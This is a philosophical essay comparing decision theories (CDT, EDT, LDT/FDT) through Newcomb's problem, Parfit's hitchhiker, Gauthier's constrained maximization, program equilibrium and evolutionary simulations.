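Non-smokers are far healthier, and one could ask Susan why she isn't. But neither her act nor her decision theory has any effect on the lesion. If an experimenter gave one group a theory that recommends smoking and another group a theory that forbids it, 20% of each group would get cancer, and only the first would have enjoyed smoking. So both of Greene's experiments favour smoking. On the face of it, EDT doesn't, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. (Some of its defenders say that Susan can already tell how much she wants to smoke, and that actually smoking would tell her nothing more.)

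The same reasoning helps with Wells's brain scan. If adopting a one-boxing theory can change the neural property before the scan, the theory helps people get the million. If the property is fixed at birth, the case looks much more like the lesion, and the one-boxers' wealth is no reason to prefer their theory. People usually describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem as reliable without specifying whether adopting a theory can change what it detects. We need to specify this before we can run Greene's second experiment.

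### Judging plans and whole strategies

Some puzzles without predictors also give us reason to evaluate something larger than an act. In one that Meacham discusses, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She values each piece at its fraction of the apple, but God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10, if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, eating one more never changes whether she is expelled. So followers of CDT and EDT take every piece and end up with 1 − 10 = −9.

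Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself in advance rather than her decision theory. Meacham is unconvinced, because if Eve could bind herself, she would have different options and so face a different problem. A theory's success in a problem one doesn't face is little comfort, especially when other theories do well in the actual problem.

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser forms the best plan available and then sticks to it, even if a different act looks better when the time comes. (David Gauthier made a related proposal about dispositions.) Someone who knows that a predictor is on the way can resolve to take one box, and will probably find the million. Greene objects that this requires advance warning. Players in Newcomb's problem usually learn about the forecast when the boxes are already in front of them. They have made no resolution, so under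 McClennen's theory they take both.

Meacham avoids this by asking what the player would have resolved, whether or not they ever did so. A comprehensive strategy, S, assigns an act to every possible decision problem. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · u(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, u(w) is its value, and ic is the player's initial degrees of belief. Meacham suggests taking these to be the degrees of belief one ought to have with no evidence. The player finds the strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the current problem. This takes no foresight or willpower. The player's evidence can still affect what they do, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for people who believe different things.

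The colon in the formula is a placeholder that can mean either the probability of w given that one follows S, as in EDT, or the probability of w if one were to follow S, as in CDT. Greene finds a problem with each. On the evidential reading, the theory implies that Susan should not smoke. But this may depend on how the lesion works. If it makes people want to smoke, then following the strategy "smoke if you want to" need not be evidence of having the lesion.

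The causal reading gets Susan's case right but has a problem when the agent doesn't know the date. Suppose the forecast takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. Adopting a one-boxing strategy before then helps to bring about the million, while adopting one afterwards only costs $1,000. Somebody with no evidence doesn't know what day it is. For a nearly perfect predictor, the theory therefore recommends one box only if the initial probability of being early enough is above about one in a thousand, and it is hard to see where that probability would come from. Greene adds that the advice shouldn't depend on it, since the benefit of using a one-boxing theory stays the same. Functional decision theory might do better, because it considers what follows from the output of a decision procedure, regardless of when the forecast happened. Greene leaves open whether it succeeds.

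### Choosing an act, adopting a rule, building an agent

Part of the dispute disappears once we specify when the choice is made. Before the forecast, almost everyone agrees about which rule to adopt. Schwarz, a firm two-boxer, says that if you could decide in advance whether to care about what would happen if you acted differently, you should decide not to care. CDT supports this, because adopting a one-boxing rule before the forecast helps cause the million to be in the box. But a CDT follower choosing a rule at noon would pick one that takes one box if the forecast is made after noon, and both if it was made earlier.

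Greene and Schwarz disagree about what this implies for somebody standing in front of the boxes. Greene holds that if we judge by decision theories, the rational act is whatever the most successful theory recommends. Schwarz thinks that rationality means making the best choice available in one's actual situation, and that the earlier choice of a rule is a different choice. Aumann's defence of rules as a way to save effort can't settle the disagreement, because the player already knows that taking both boxes adds $1,000 and has nothing left to check. The averages can't settle it either, because both sides accept them. It would help to have an argument that a good reason to adopt a rule is also a reason to follow it after the benefit has arrived. Greene assumes an answer to this question when fixing the independent variable in the experiments.

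Building an agent is different again, because the builder and the agent may be in different positions. If the forecast is made before a player is born, nothing the player does, including adopting a theory, can influence it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case might be testing an "agent generator", the process that produced the player, rather than the player's rationality. Someone in charge of that process could still have influenced the forecast. A builder who follows CDT and expects a predictor to inspect the finished agent should therefore build one that takes one box, even if the builder would personally take both. But if the predictor has already forecast what the builder will make and filled the box accordingly, the builder faces Newcomb's problem too. CDT then recommends building a two-boxer, while EDT recommends building a one-boxer.

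## What changes when others can detect a player's rule?

Newcomb's predictor is imaginary, but people often guess each other's intentions from a face, a voice or a reputation. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at night. The traveller promises a passing driver a reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But the traveller never does anything that makes them worse off, so they wouldn't pay once home, and they can't lie convincingly. The driver sees this and leaves the traveller there. Philosophers now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker.

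Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the reward is $1,000, and the driver judges intentions correctly 70% of the time. Counting a free ride home as zero, the results are:

| | Driver judges correctly (70%) | Driver is mistaken (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller will pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$300,700 |
| Traveller won't pay | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$700,000 |

With these stakes, a traveller who would pay does better even if the driver predicts correctly only slightly more than half the time. Once home, though, the traveller gains nothing by paying. LDT followers still pay, but followers of CDT and EDT keep the money, just as they take both boxes when they can see what is inside. Drivers therefore tend to leave CDT and EDT followers behind.

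Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the driver can also lose money. Suppose the detour costs the driver $300 and only 10 travellers in 100 would pay. If the driver judges travellers with 70% accuracy, 7 of those 10 look honest, but so do 27 of the other 90. A traveller who looks honest therefore has only a 21% chance of paying, and the driver should stop for nobody. If half of all travellers would pay, that chance rises to 70%, and the driver should stop for anyone who looks honest. So whether an honest traveller gets a ride depends on how many other travellers are honest, as well as on the driver's judgment.

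### When constraint pays

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier built a general argument on this kind of case. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for themselves. A constrained maximizer keeps a mutually beneficial agreement if they expect the other party to keep it too, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them, so they would never do worse than straightforward maximizers.

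Gauthier thought that real people are only "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but make mistakes. To find out when constraint still pays, let exploiting someone earn 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual non-cooperation u′, and being the victim of exploitation 0. Then let

- p be the chance that two constrained players recognise each other and cooperate,
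- q be the chance that a straightforward player manages to exploit a constrained one, and
- r be the share of constrained players in the population.

In all other cases, both players get u′. The averages are therefore

Constrained: u′ + r·p·(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)·q·u′

Straightforward: u′ + r·q·(1 − u′)

A constrained player gains u″ − u′ from each successful partnership and loses u′ to each exploiter. A straightforward player gains 1 − u′ from each victim. Requiring the constrained average to be higher, and dividing by r·q·(u″ − u′), gives Gauthier's condition:

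p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. Constrained players must then be at least three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a straightforward player they meet.

With these payoffs, the threshold simplifies to 1 + 1/r:

| Share of constrained players | p/q must exceed |
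|---|---|
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 100% | 2 |

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4, constrained players do better than unconstrained ones when they make up more than a third of the population. Under the replicator dynamics, they take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it, so the choice between dispositions is another stag hunt. The calculation explains how a trustworthy population could sustain itself, but not how the first few trustworthy people could have prospered, unless they hardly ever made mistakes or mostly met each other.

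Critics have objected to treating r as fixed. In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) points out that Gauthier expects players to respond to each other when they choose actions, but takes others' dispositions as given when a player chooses one. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argues that it still applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This is a serious problem if the aim is to show that rational people would all choose constraint, because when few others have chosen it, each has a reason not to. It matters less for evolution, where selection acts on whatever the current share is.

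Mintoff also finds a gap in the simpler case where everyone's disposition is visible. If Ann and Ben will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, they may both cooperate or both defect, and knowing each other's dispositions doesn't tell them which. Defining constrained players as people who cooperate with other constrained players is circular. Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. This avoids the circularity because Ann can check how Ben behaves as a second mover without first working out what he will do in the present game.

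### Is it rational to keep the promise?

In a passage Greene quotes, Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative. He concluded that acting on such a disposition is also rational, even when the act makes the person worse off. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that acting on a disposition can be irrational even when it was rational to acquire it.

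In the main example, two people on a desert island can see each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. For protection, the other becomes someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the other hands over a coconut. Ignoring threats was the best disposition to acquire, but acting on it now means dying rather than giving up the coconut.

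Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later retreated to the view that a disposition must still look beneficial overall, which no longer recommends death if ignoring threats has turned out badly. Parfit replies by supposing that the disposition had once saved the person's life, so that acquiring it was still a net benefit. To make survival clearly worthwhile, Parfit adds that rescuers have just landed on the beach. The only test that handles this version asks whether having the disposition is beneficial now:

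| Acting on a disposition is rational if | Threat over a coconut | The same threat, if the disposition once saved the person's life | Hitchhiker, once home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring it seemed beneficial at the time | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Pay |
| Acquiring it still seems beneficial overall | Give up the coconut | Refuse and die | Pay |
| Having it seems beneficial now | Give up the coconut | Give up the coconut | Keep the money |

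But that test no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but may only put them at a disadvantage by the time they have to carry it out. After the lift, being willing to pay no longer helps the traveller unless they are already looking for another one.

A second example shows more clearly that a useful disposition can lead to a senseless act. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that the crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and is already convinced. Burning the manuscripts then does only harm, yet on Gauthier's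 view it is still rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory. Parfit replies that a useful belief can be false, which Gauthier had accepted in discussing a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Parfit's arguments are persuasive about whether the act is rational, but they don't affect the inequality, which only compares what two kinds of people earn. The traveller who pays still has the better prospects, whether or not paying is rational.

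A more practical difficulty is that a player would do even better by appearing trustworthy without being so. Gauthier's reply depended on translucency, but Parfit reports that Gauthier later gave up the claim that people can't deceive others, and appealed instead to the benefits of being able to promise sincerely. Parfit doubts that these benefits are large enough. The inequality also uses one value of q for everybody, but a gifted liar exploits people more often than average, and so may do better without constraint even in a population where most people should adopt it.

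According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier goes further in his recent essays, arguing that the orthodox theory of rational choice is mistaken. He proposes a theory based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The theory recommends cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma directly, instead of deriving cooperation from the benefits of a disposition to cooperate.

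### Danielson's contests

Peter Danielson asked what kind of player to build for prisoner's dilemmas against a variety of opponents. His players were computer programs that could read and run each other before choosing an action. A builder doesn't have to persuade anyone to act on a disposition, because the program carries it out.

Programs that run each other to choose their actions may never reach a decision. Suppose one program copies its opponent's action and the other does the opposite. No pair of actions satisfies both, and the programs may go on running each other forever. Two copiers have the problem that Mintoff describes, since both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would satisfy them. Danielson wrote workable approximations of two conditional rules that cooperate with copies of themselves, but these approximations still cannot finish running against every possible program.

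One is a version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, which cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return. The other, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if its own cooperation is necessary to get the opponent's. With the payoffs used for the prisoner's dilemma at the start, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account implies these scores:

| Payoff to | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against constrained | Against reciprocal |
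|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator never earns less than the constrained one, and it earns a point more against unconditional cooperators by exploiting them. This exploitation also helps protect cooperation. In a population of constrained players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else and can become common by chance. Once they exceed half the population, a defector earns more than the residents. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving out the unconditional cooperators that defectors depend on.

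The advantage of reciprocal cooperators depends on which other programs can enter the population. For example, a "protector" runs its opponent's program against an unconditional cooperator, then cooperates only if the opponent cooperated in that test. Protectors cooperate with each other and with unconditional cooperators, but defect against reciprocal cooperators. In a population of these three types, protectors earn more than reciprocal cooperators whenever protectors are in the majority. The population mix therefore still matters when players can read each other's programs, because they can use what they read to enforce different standards.

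### Preferences that evolve

Evolution may be able to produce trustworthy players without anyone designing them. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argues that situations like the hitchhiker's select for people who pay, and that these people feel they should pay. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates selection among followers of different decision theories. Economists more often study how preferences evolve.

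Their method is the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. As Galeazzi and Franke explain, players choose the action that best satisfies their preferences, but selection depends on their actual payoffs. Güth and Yaari showed that a preference for reciprocating can spread when opponents can see it, much as pride wins better offers for Aumann's responders. (Heller and Winter's model applies similar reasoning to the ways players group games.)

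The Cournot duopoly discussed earlier shows how much visibility matters. Suppose one firm's owner loves large sales and always produces 6 units, while most firms maximize profit and produce 4 when they meet. A rival that sees the owner's preference cuts its output to 3, and the owner earns 18. A rival that doesn't see it produces 4, the price falls to 2, and the owner earns 12. Since ordinary firms earn 16 from each other, the owner earns more than they do only if rivals notice the preference more than two thirds of the time.

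Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) asked what happens if any preference at all can arise. They call an outcome efficient if it gives the highest payoff that two players can earn by following the same strategy. For outcomes in which everyone takes the same action, without randomizing, their results are roughly these:

| Players see each other's preferences | Outcomes that can last | In the prisoner's dilemma |
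|---|---|---|
| Always | Only efficient ones | Mutual cooperation |
| Very rarely | Only Nash equilibria, but some inefficient ones fail | Neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection |
| Never | Only Nash equilibria | Mutual defection |

If players can see each other's preferences, newcomers can treat residents as the residents treat each other, while getting a better outcome among themselves. An inefficient outcome therefore can't last. Cooperation can last if the residents group payoffs as Halpern and colleagues describe, because when a newcomer tries to exploit them, both sides end up defecting.

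If preferences are hidden, unusual ones can't change how an opponent behaves, so a player whose preferences lead away from the most profitable reply earns less. Galeazzi and Franke quote the view that studying hidden preferences "leads to no new results", because selection produces the same behaviour as it would if it acted on strategies directly. Their own regret minimizers complicate this view, because thinking in terms of regret can help players who have no definite belief about the opponent.

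Even a slight chance of recognising another player's type can give conditional cooperators an advantage over defectors. Suppose each player recognises the other's type with probability s, independently of whether the other does. A few newcomers enter a population of defectors, cooperating when they recognise another newcomer and defecting otherwise. They earn 1 point against defectors, as defectors do against each other. When two newcomers meet, each loses 1 point by cooperating with probability s and gains 2 points from the other's cooperation with probability s, relative to mutual defection. Each therefore averages 1 + s, which is more than defectors earn, however small s is.

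The same newcomers would find it harder to invade a population of hare hunters. In the stag hunt where a joint stag is worth 6 and a hare 2, a newcomer who recognises another and hunts stag earns 6s on average, where s is the probability that the other recognises the newcomer too and joins in. Hunting hare would earn 2, so hunting stag is better only if s is more than one third. The prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape because cooperating alone still gives the other player more than the cooperator loses, whereas hunting stag alone helps nobody.

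### When like meets like

Cooperation can also evolve without players detecting each other's rules, if similar players tend to meet. Biologists and economists call this assortative matching. Relatives often interact with each other, neighbours copy each other's habits, and players on Pi and colleagues' networks end up next to others of their type.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) studied it with hidden preferences. They let σ measure how strongly like meets like. If a new type is very rare, one of its members meets another with probability σ and meets a resident otherwise. Random matching is σ = 0, and σ = 1 means that players only ever meet their own type. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours people who choose an action x against an opponent's action y to maximize

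(1 − κ) · u(x,y) + κ · u(x,x)

where κ, the degree of morality, equals σ. Here u(x,y) is the player's actual payoff, while u(x,x) is what the player would get if the opponent did the same thing. Alger and Weibull call someone with these preferences *homo moralis*. At κ = 0 they care only about their own payoff, and at κ = 1 they do whatever would be best if both players did it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting raises u(x,y) by 1 whatever the opponent does, while cooperating raises u(x,x) by 1. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates if κ is more than one half. Counting payoffs directly gives the same threshold for σ, because a rare cooperator meets another with probability σ and earns 2σ on average, while defectors earn about 1.

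This result helps explain how the first few trustworthy people in Gauthier's model can prosper. They don't need to recognise each other if they meet each other often enough. But the people who benefit need not be conditional cooperators, and once κ exceeds one half they cooperate even with someone they know will defect. They do well because they seldom meet defectors, so a change in who meets whom could undo their success.

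### Programs that check each other's code

A program's text is more reliable evidence of a player's rule than a facial expression is. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to define program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to a referee, who runs each program with the text of both as input and carries out the actions they choose. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

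In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and defecting still strictly dominates cooperating as an action.

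The program only compares two pieces of text and never runs its opponent, so it can't get caught in the endless loops that were a problem for Danielson's players. It also avoids the hitchhiker's temptation, because neither player can break the agreement once the referee has the programs.

Cooperation isn't the only equilibrium, though. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by changing only their own. Open code can also enforce unequal bargains. Suppose Ann's program cooperates 60% of the time and Ben's always cooperates, but each program defects if the other's text differs from what they agreed. Ann averages 2.4 and Ben 1.2. Ben would prefer an equal bargain, but if he submits a different program he gets at most 1. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain a very wide range of payoffs in this way, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee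 alone.

The main weakness is that two programs cooperate only if their text is identical. An extra space, a different variable name or another programming language makes otherwise equivalent programs defect against each other. Two designers who both want to cooperate will fail unless they have agreed on the exact text, which is especially awkward when they work separately or when language models write the programs. If a population contains two versions of the program, each cooperates only with copies of itself, like the cliques that recognise each other by their opening moves, and the more common version spreads.

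Checking behaviour instead of text would solve this, but it again risks endless loops. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that avoids them. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would respond to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every step has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 20 steps. It ends in cooperation, which every program along it then copies, so the two programs cooperate even if their texts are completely different.

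Because of this tolerance, the program cooperates 5% of the time against a constant defector, which lowers its average payoff only slightly, from 1 to 0.95. The defector averages 1.1, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating, so it has no incentive to defect. But this works only if the simulation matches what the opponent does in the real game. An opponent can cooperate when tested and defect in the real game if it can replace its program after the other side has inspected it, or if its program can tell a simulation from the real game.

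## When is a contest between decision theories fair?

Programs that read or simulate each other can cooperate at little risk, but Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, asked what happens when players know the make-up of the population and can't tell its members apart. In one version, 99 players follow a logical decision theory (LDT) and one follows causal decision theory (CDT). LDT treats the choices of everyone who uses the same procedure as settled together. Each player plays a single prisoner's dilemma against every other player, with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used at the start.

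| The LDT players | Each LDT player earns | The CDT player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 98 × 2 + 0 = 196 | 99 × 3 = 297 |
| Defect | 99 | 99 |

The LDT players cooperate because they prefer 196 to 99, and the CDT player earns 50% more than they do. This is awkward for defenders of LDT, who argue that it does as well as CDT on ordinary problems and better wherever predictors or copies are involved.

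The pattern would hold with a few more CDT players, because LDT players keep cooperating as long as there are at least 51 of them. With exactly 51, each LDT player earns 100, while each of the 49 CDT players earns 201. With only 50 LDT players, cooperating would earn them 98 each, so everybody defects and gets 99. If strategies that earn more spread, CDT players will increase to about half the population, and cooperation will then collapse.

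Wei Dai also put the case as a design problem. Two programs follow timeless decision theory (TDT), a member of the LDT family, and they read the code of a third program that you submit. Two of the three, drawn at random, then play one prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT program has an even chance of facing the other when it plays. Cooperating gets it 2.5 on average and defecting gets it 1, so both TDT programs cooperate. Your program gets 6 whenever it plays, whereas a TDT program would have gotten 5. So even a designer who follows LDT should apparently submit a CDT program.

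The two TDT programs could deter this by defecting whenever the third program follows CDT, which would cut the CDT program's payoff to 1. But this only deters a designer who anticipates it, so it can't stop a random mutation from producing a CDT player.

### Two replies on behalf of LDT

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, gives two replies. One is that the advantage isn't specific to CDT. Suppose the CDT player is replaced by one that follows a slightly different version of LDT and knows that its choice isn't tied to the others'. It will also defect and earn 297, but it will still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

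This reply has a drawback. If a slight difference in procedure is enough to make a player's choice independent of the others', then 100 LDT players with slightly different procedures can all reason that way, and all will defect and earn 99. Designers who work separately won't write identical programs, so LDT's promise of cooperation means little unless it holds despite such differences. But if it does hold, the choice of the player with the variant procedure is linked to the others' after all, so that player cooperates and earns 198.

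The other reply is that the two kinds of player don't face the same opponents. Part of this difference is easy to remove. The CDT player meets 99 LDT players, while each LDT player meets 98 of them and the CDT player. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's Arbital page proposes keeping the line-up fixed except for one place, and comparing how each kind of player does in that place. With 99 LDT players in the other places, an LDT player earns 198 points and a CDT player 297, so the difference in opponents accounts for only 2 points of the CDT player's original 101-point lead.

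The other players' choices still mirror the LDT player's but not the CDT player's. Yudkowsky compares this to finding a $20 bill in the street when, two days earlier, a powerful predictor bombed an orphanage if LDT's output was going to be "pick up the bill". An LDT player leaves the money, while a CDT player takes it and argues that the same $20 was available to both, since the predictor has already gone. From the LDT player's point of view, picking up the bill had terrible consequences if LDT chose it, but not if CDT did.

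The comparison is too favorable to LDT. The bomb penalizes LDT's output, whereas the mirroring in Wei Dai's case helps LDT players and is why they earn 196 and not 99. If we take Yudkowsky's concession at face value, even the bomb seems enough to refute the general claim that LDT players get rich on a strictly wider class of fair problems than CDT players do, and the tournament looks like a fairly natural situation.

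Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) still lists the case as unsolved, because a CDT player surrounded by LDT players seems to have a good reason not to become more like them. One response there is that no theory could win every contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. If one player is a rock that always goes straight, any sensible driver will swerve. Two copies of an ideal theory would have to share the gains, perhaps by tossing a coin, so the rock does better against the ideal theory than the theory does against itself.

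Wei Dai answers that a rock isn't a decision theory. That doesn't establish a universal winner, but the original puzzle remains, because the CDT player is choosing between two theories of what is rational. The same respondent suggests that the CDT player could switch to a learning-based relative of LDT and lose nothing, if its starting beliefs made it slower than the others to lower its demands. This leaves open how it should choose those beliefs.

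### Greene's condition

It would help to have a test of fairness that doesn't assume either theory. Greene calls a problem theory-extensional if the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory a player uses. Newcomb's problem passes, because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever reasoning leads to it. A problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT fails, and Greene thinks we can learn nothing about CDT from it. Counting the deaths against CDT would be like rejecting a flu treatment because a placebo did better, when someone had poisoned everyone who got the treatment and no one else. When judging ideal theories, Greene also requires players to have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate.

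The orphanage bomb seems to fail the condition about theories, because its trigger refers to LDT. Wei Dai's tournament passes, because each payoff depends on the two players' actions and not on their theories. A defender of LDT could object that the same choice gets different rewards, since defecting is worth 99 to an LDT player and 297 to a CDT player. But an LDT player gets 99 only if all the LDT players defect. If an experimenter changes one player's theory and leaves the other 99 players alone, that player gets 297 for defecting, whichever theory they use.

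The case therefore counts as fair under Greene's condition, and CDT wins it. This is consistent with Greene's suspicion that no decision theory does best in every fair problem. It is more troubling for anyone who hoped that a fairness condition would leave LDT unbeaten.

### The three-player puzzle

A puzzle from 2011 looks worse for LDT because its players can read each other's code. A powerful being repeatedly draws three players at random from a large population, erases their memories, shows each the others' source code, and asks each in private to cooperate or defect. A cooperator gives 3 offspring to each of the other two players and none to itself. A defector gives itself 2. Offspring inherit their parent's decision theory and replace the parent in the population. Each player wants as many offspring of its own as possible and doesn't care about other relatives.

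Suppose the population contains TDT players and constant defectors. Two TDT players who meet a defector get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, so they cooperate. A TDT player drawn with two defectors defects, because neither of their choices is tied to its own.

| Group | Each TDT player | Each defector |
|---|---|---|
| Three TDT players | 6 | – |
| Two TDT players and a defector | 3 | 8 |
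| One TDT player and two defectors | 2 | 2 |
| Three defectors | – | 2 |

If x is the share of TDT players, the averages are

TDT: 6x² + 3 · 2x(1 − x) + 2(1 − x)²

Defector: 2 + 6x²

TDT players average 2x(1 − 2x) more offspring than defectors, where x is the TDT share of the population. That share grows when it is below half and shrinks when it is above half, so the two types settle at equal shares. Each player then averages 3.5 offspring, compared with 6 in a population of TDT players alone. If defecting instead gives a player 200 and cooperating gives each of the others 201, the difference becomes 2x(1 − 101x), and defectors end up outnumbering TDT players by 100 to 1.

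Suppose the population also includes clique players, who cooperate only if both of the others are clique players. They displace the constant defectors, because they never earn less than a defector and earn 4 more when three of them meet. When only clique and TDT players remain, clique players earn more at any mix, so they take over in the long run. When they are rare, they usually meet two TDT players and earn 8, while the TDT players earn 6 with each other. When they are common, they earn 6 and a TDT player earns 2.

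The usual reply is that TDT players did what they set out to do. They wanted offspring of their own, and cooperating beside a defector raised that number from 2 to 3. The contest scored them on population share, which they didn't care about. Some critics answered, correctly, that TDT players would have had far more descendants had they all refused to feed defectors. Over ten generations, a family that multiplies by 3.5 each time reaches about 276,000, and one that multiplies by 6 reaches 60 million. But the puzzle stipulates that players don't care about grandchildren or later generations.

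This defends TDT against the charge that it makes a mistake, but it doesn't make TDT players with these goals a good choice for someone who wants a lineage to last. Such a person would want players that care about distant descendants, and those would probably turn away defectors much as clique players do. Even then, they might do only as well as clique players. Clique players would still refuse to cooperate with them, and whichever group was more common at the start would tend to win.

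### Topper's simulations

Topper would rather settle such questions by simulation than by argument, and ran functional decision theory (FDT), another member of the LDT family, against CDT in three games. After each generation, 1% of players reproduce, another 1% die, and 0.1% switch to a random type. High earners are more likely to reproduce, and low earners are more likely to die.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT players, CDT players and unconditional cooperators. Before choosing, each player gets a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT players cooperate only when the signal is "FDT". In the first generation, FDT players average a payoff of 6.8, against 6.1 for CDT players and 3.1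 for the cooperators, and they later take over the population.

The signal has to be fairly accurate. An FDT player who reads "FDT" should cooperate if the chance that the opponent follows FDT and has also read "FDT" is above one half, because cooperating earns 7 with that chance and 1 otherwise, while defecting always earns 4. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, this requires an accuracy of about 64%. This is consistent with Topper's runs, in which FDT players always defected and did no better than CDT players at 60% and below, but eventually took over at about 65%.

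FDT also won when CDT players started with a large majority, but only with the help of mutation, which kept adding FDT players. With mutation switched off, CDT stayed ahead by about nine to one. (Topper reports that FDT players began cooperating when the two types were about equally common. The condition above gives that threshold for signals of about 65% accuracy. With 90% accuracy they should have begun at about 6.5% of the population.)

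Topper acknowledges that the model has an odd feature: a player who gets a false signal defects even if every player follows FDT and knows that everyone else does. If this were corrected, players who were certain that everyone followed FDT would cooperate whatever the signal, and the first CDT mutant would earn 10 a game while they earned 7. If FDT players always used the plan that was best for them as a group, they would ignore the signals once they exceeded about 95% of the population, so defectors could hold on to about 5%. Topper's conclusion that CDT cannot invade a population of FDT players therefore depends on this odd feature, and Wei Dai's problem returns on a small scale without it.

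The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, worth 1,000 and 10,000, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The predictor fills the larger box for players it expects to leave the smaller one when they see both full. Unlike in the version discussed earlier, a player who finds the larger box empty may take the 1,000 without making the prediction wrong. FDT players average 9,910 and CDT players 1,100, and FDT spreads so fast that it reaches the same share within 200 generations even from a population of only CDT players. With random payoffs and a random accuracy above 50%, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. When the predictor is too inaccurate or the smaller box too valuable, FDT players also take both boxes, and the two types earn the same.

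In the third game, everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of the players guess at random. In the first round FDT players guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT players guess 23.68. FDT settles at about 78% of the population and CDT at 22%.

This result is the weakest of the three. Topper's CDT players leave other CDT players out when they estimate the average, on the grounds that CDT treats the others' choices as independent of one's own. But a player can still predict a choice that it treats as independent. A CDT player who expected the other CDT players to think as it did would guess 20, and so would an FDT player facing such opponents. The average would be 30, both guesses would be right, and neither player would do better than the other. Topper admits that the CDT players' reasoning is rather shallow. The contest is unfair by Greene's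 standard, because the CDT players lose due to a false belief rather than their theory.

Topper also left out evidential decision theory (EDT), citing its problems and unpopularity, so the simulations provide no evidence on whether FDT does better than EDT.

### Is there a neutral measure?

Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed the simulating program described earlier, doubts that any contest can settle which decision theory is best. Oesterheld holds that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. Finding one is probably as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure leads fairly directly to a theory it favours.

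Wei Dai's case shows why. An LDT player has cooperated and earned 196. To say whether this was a good choice, we need to know what defecting would have earned:

| Account of what would have happened | Defecting would have earned | So cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: the others would still have cooperated | 98 × 3 + 1 = 295 | Lost 99 |
| LDT: the other LDT players would have defected too | 99 | Gained 97 |

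Both sides agree about the 196. They disagree about the number to subtract from it, and that number comes from the theory under evaluation.

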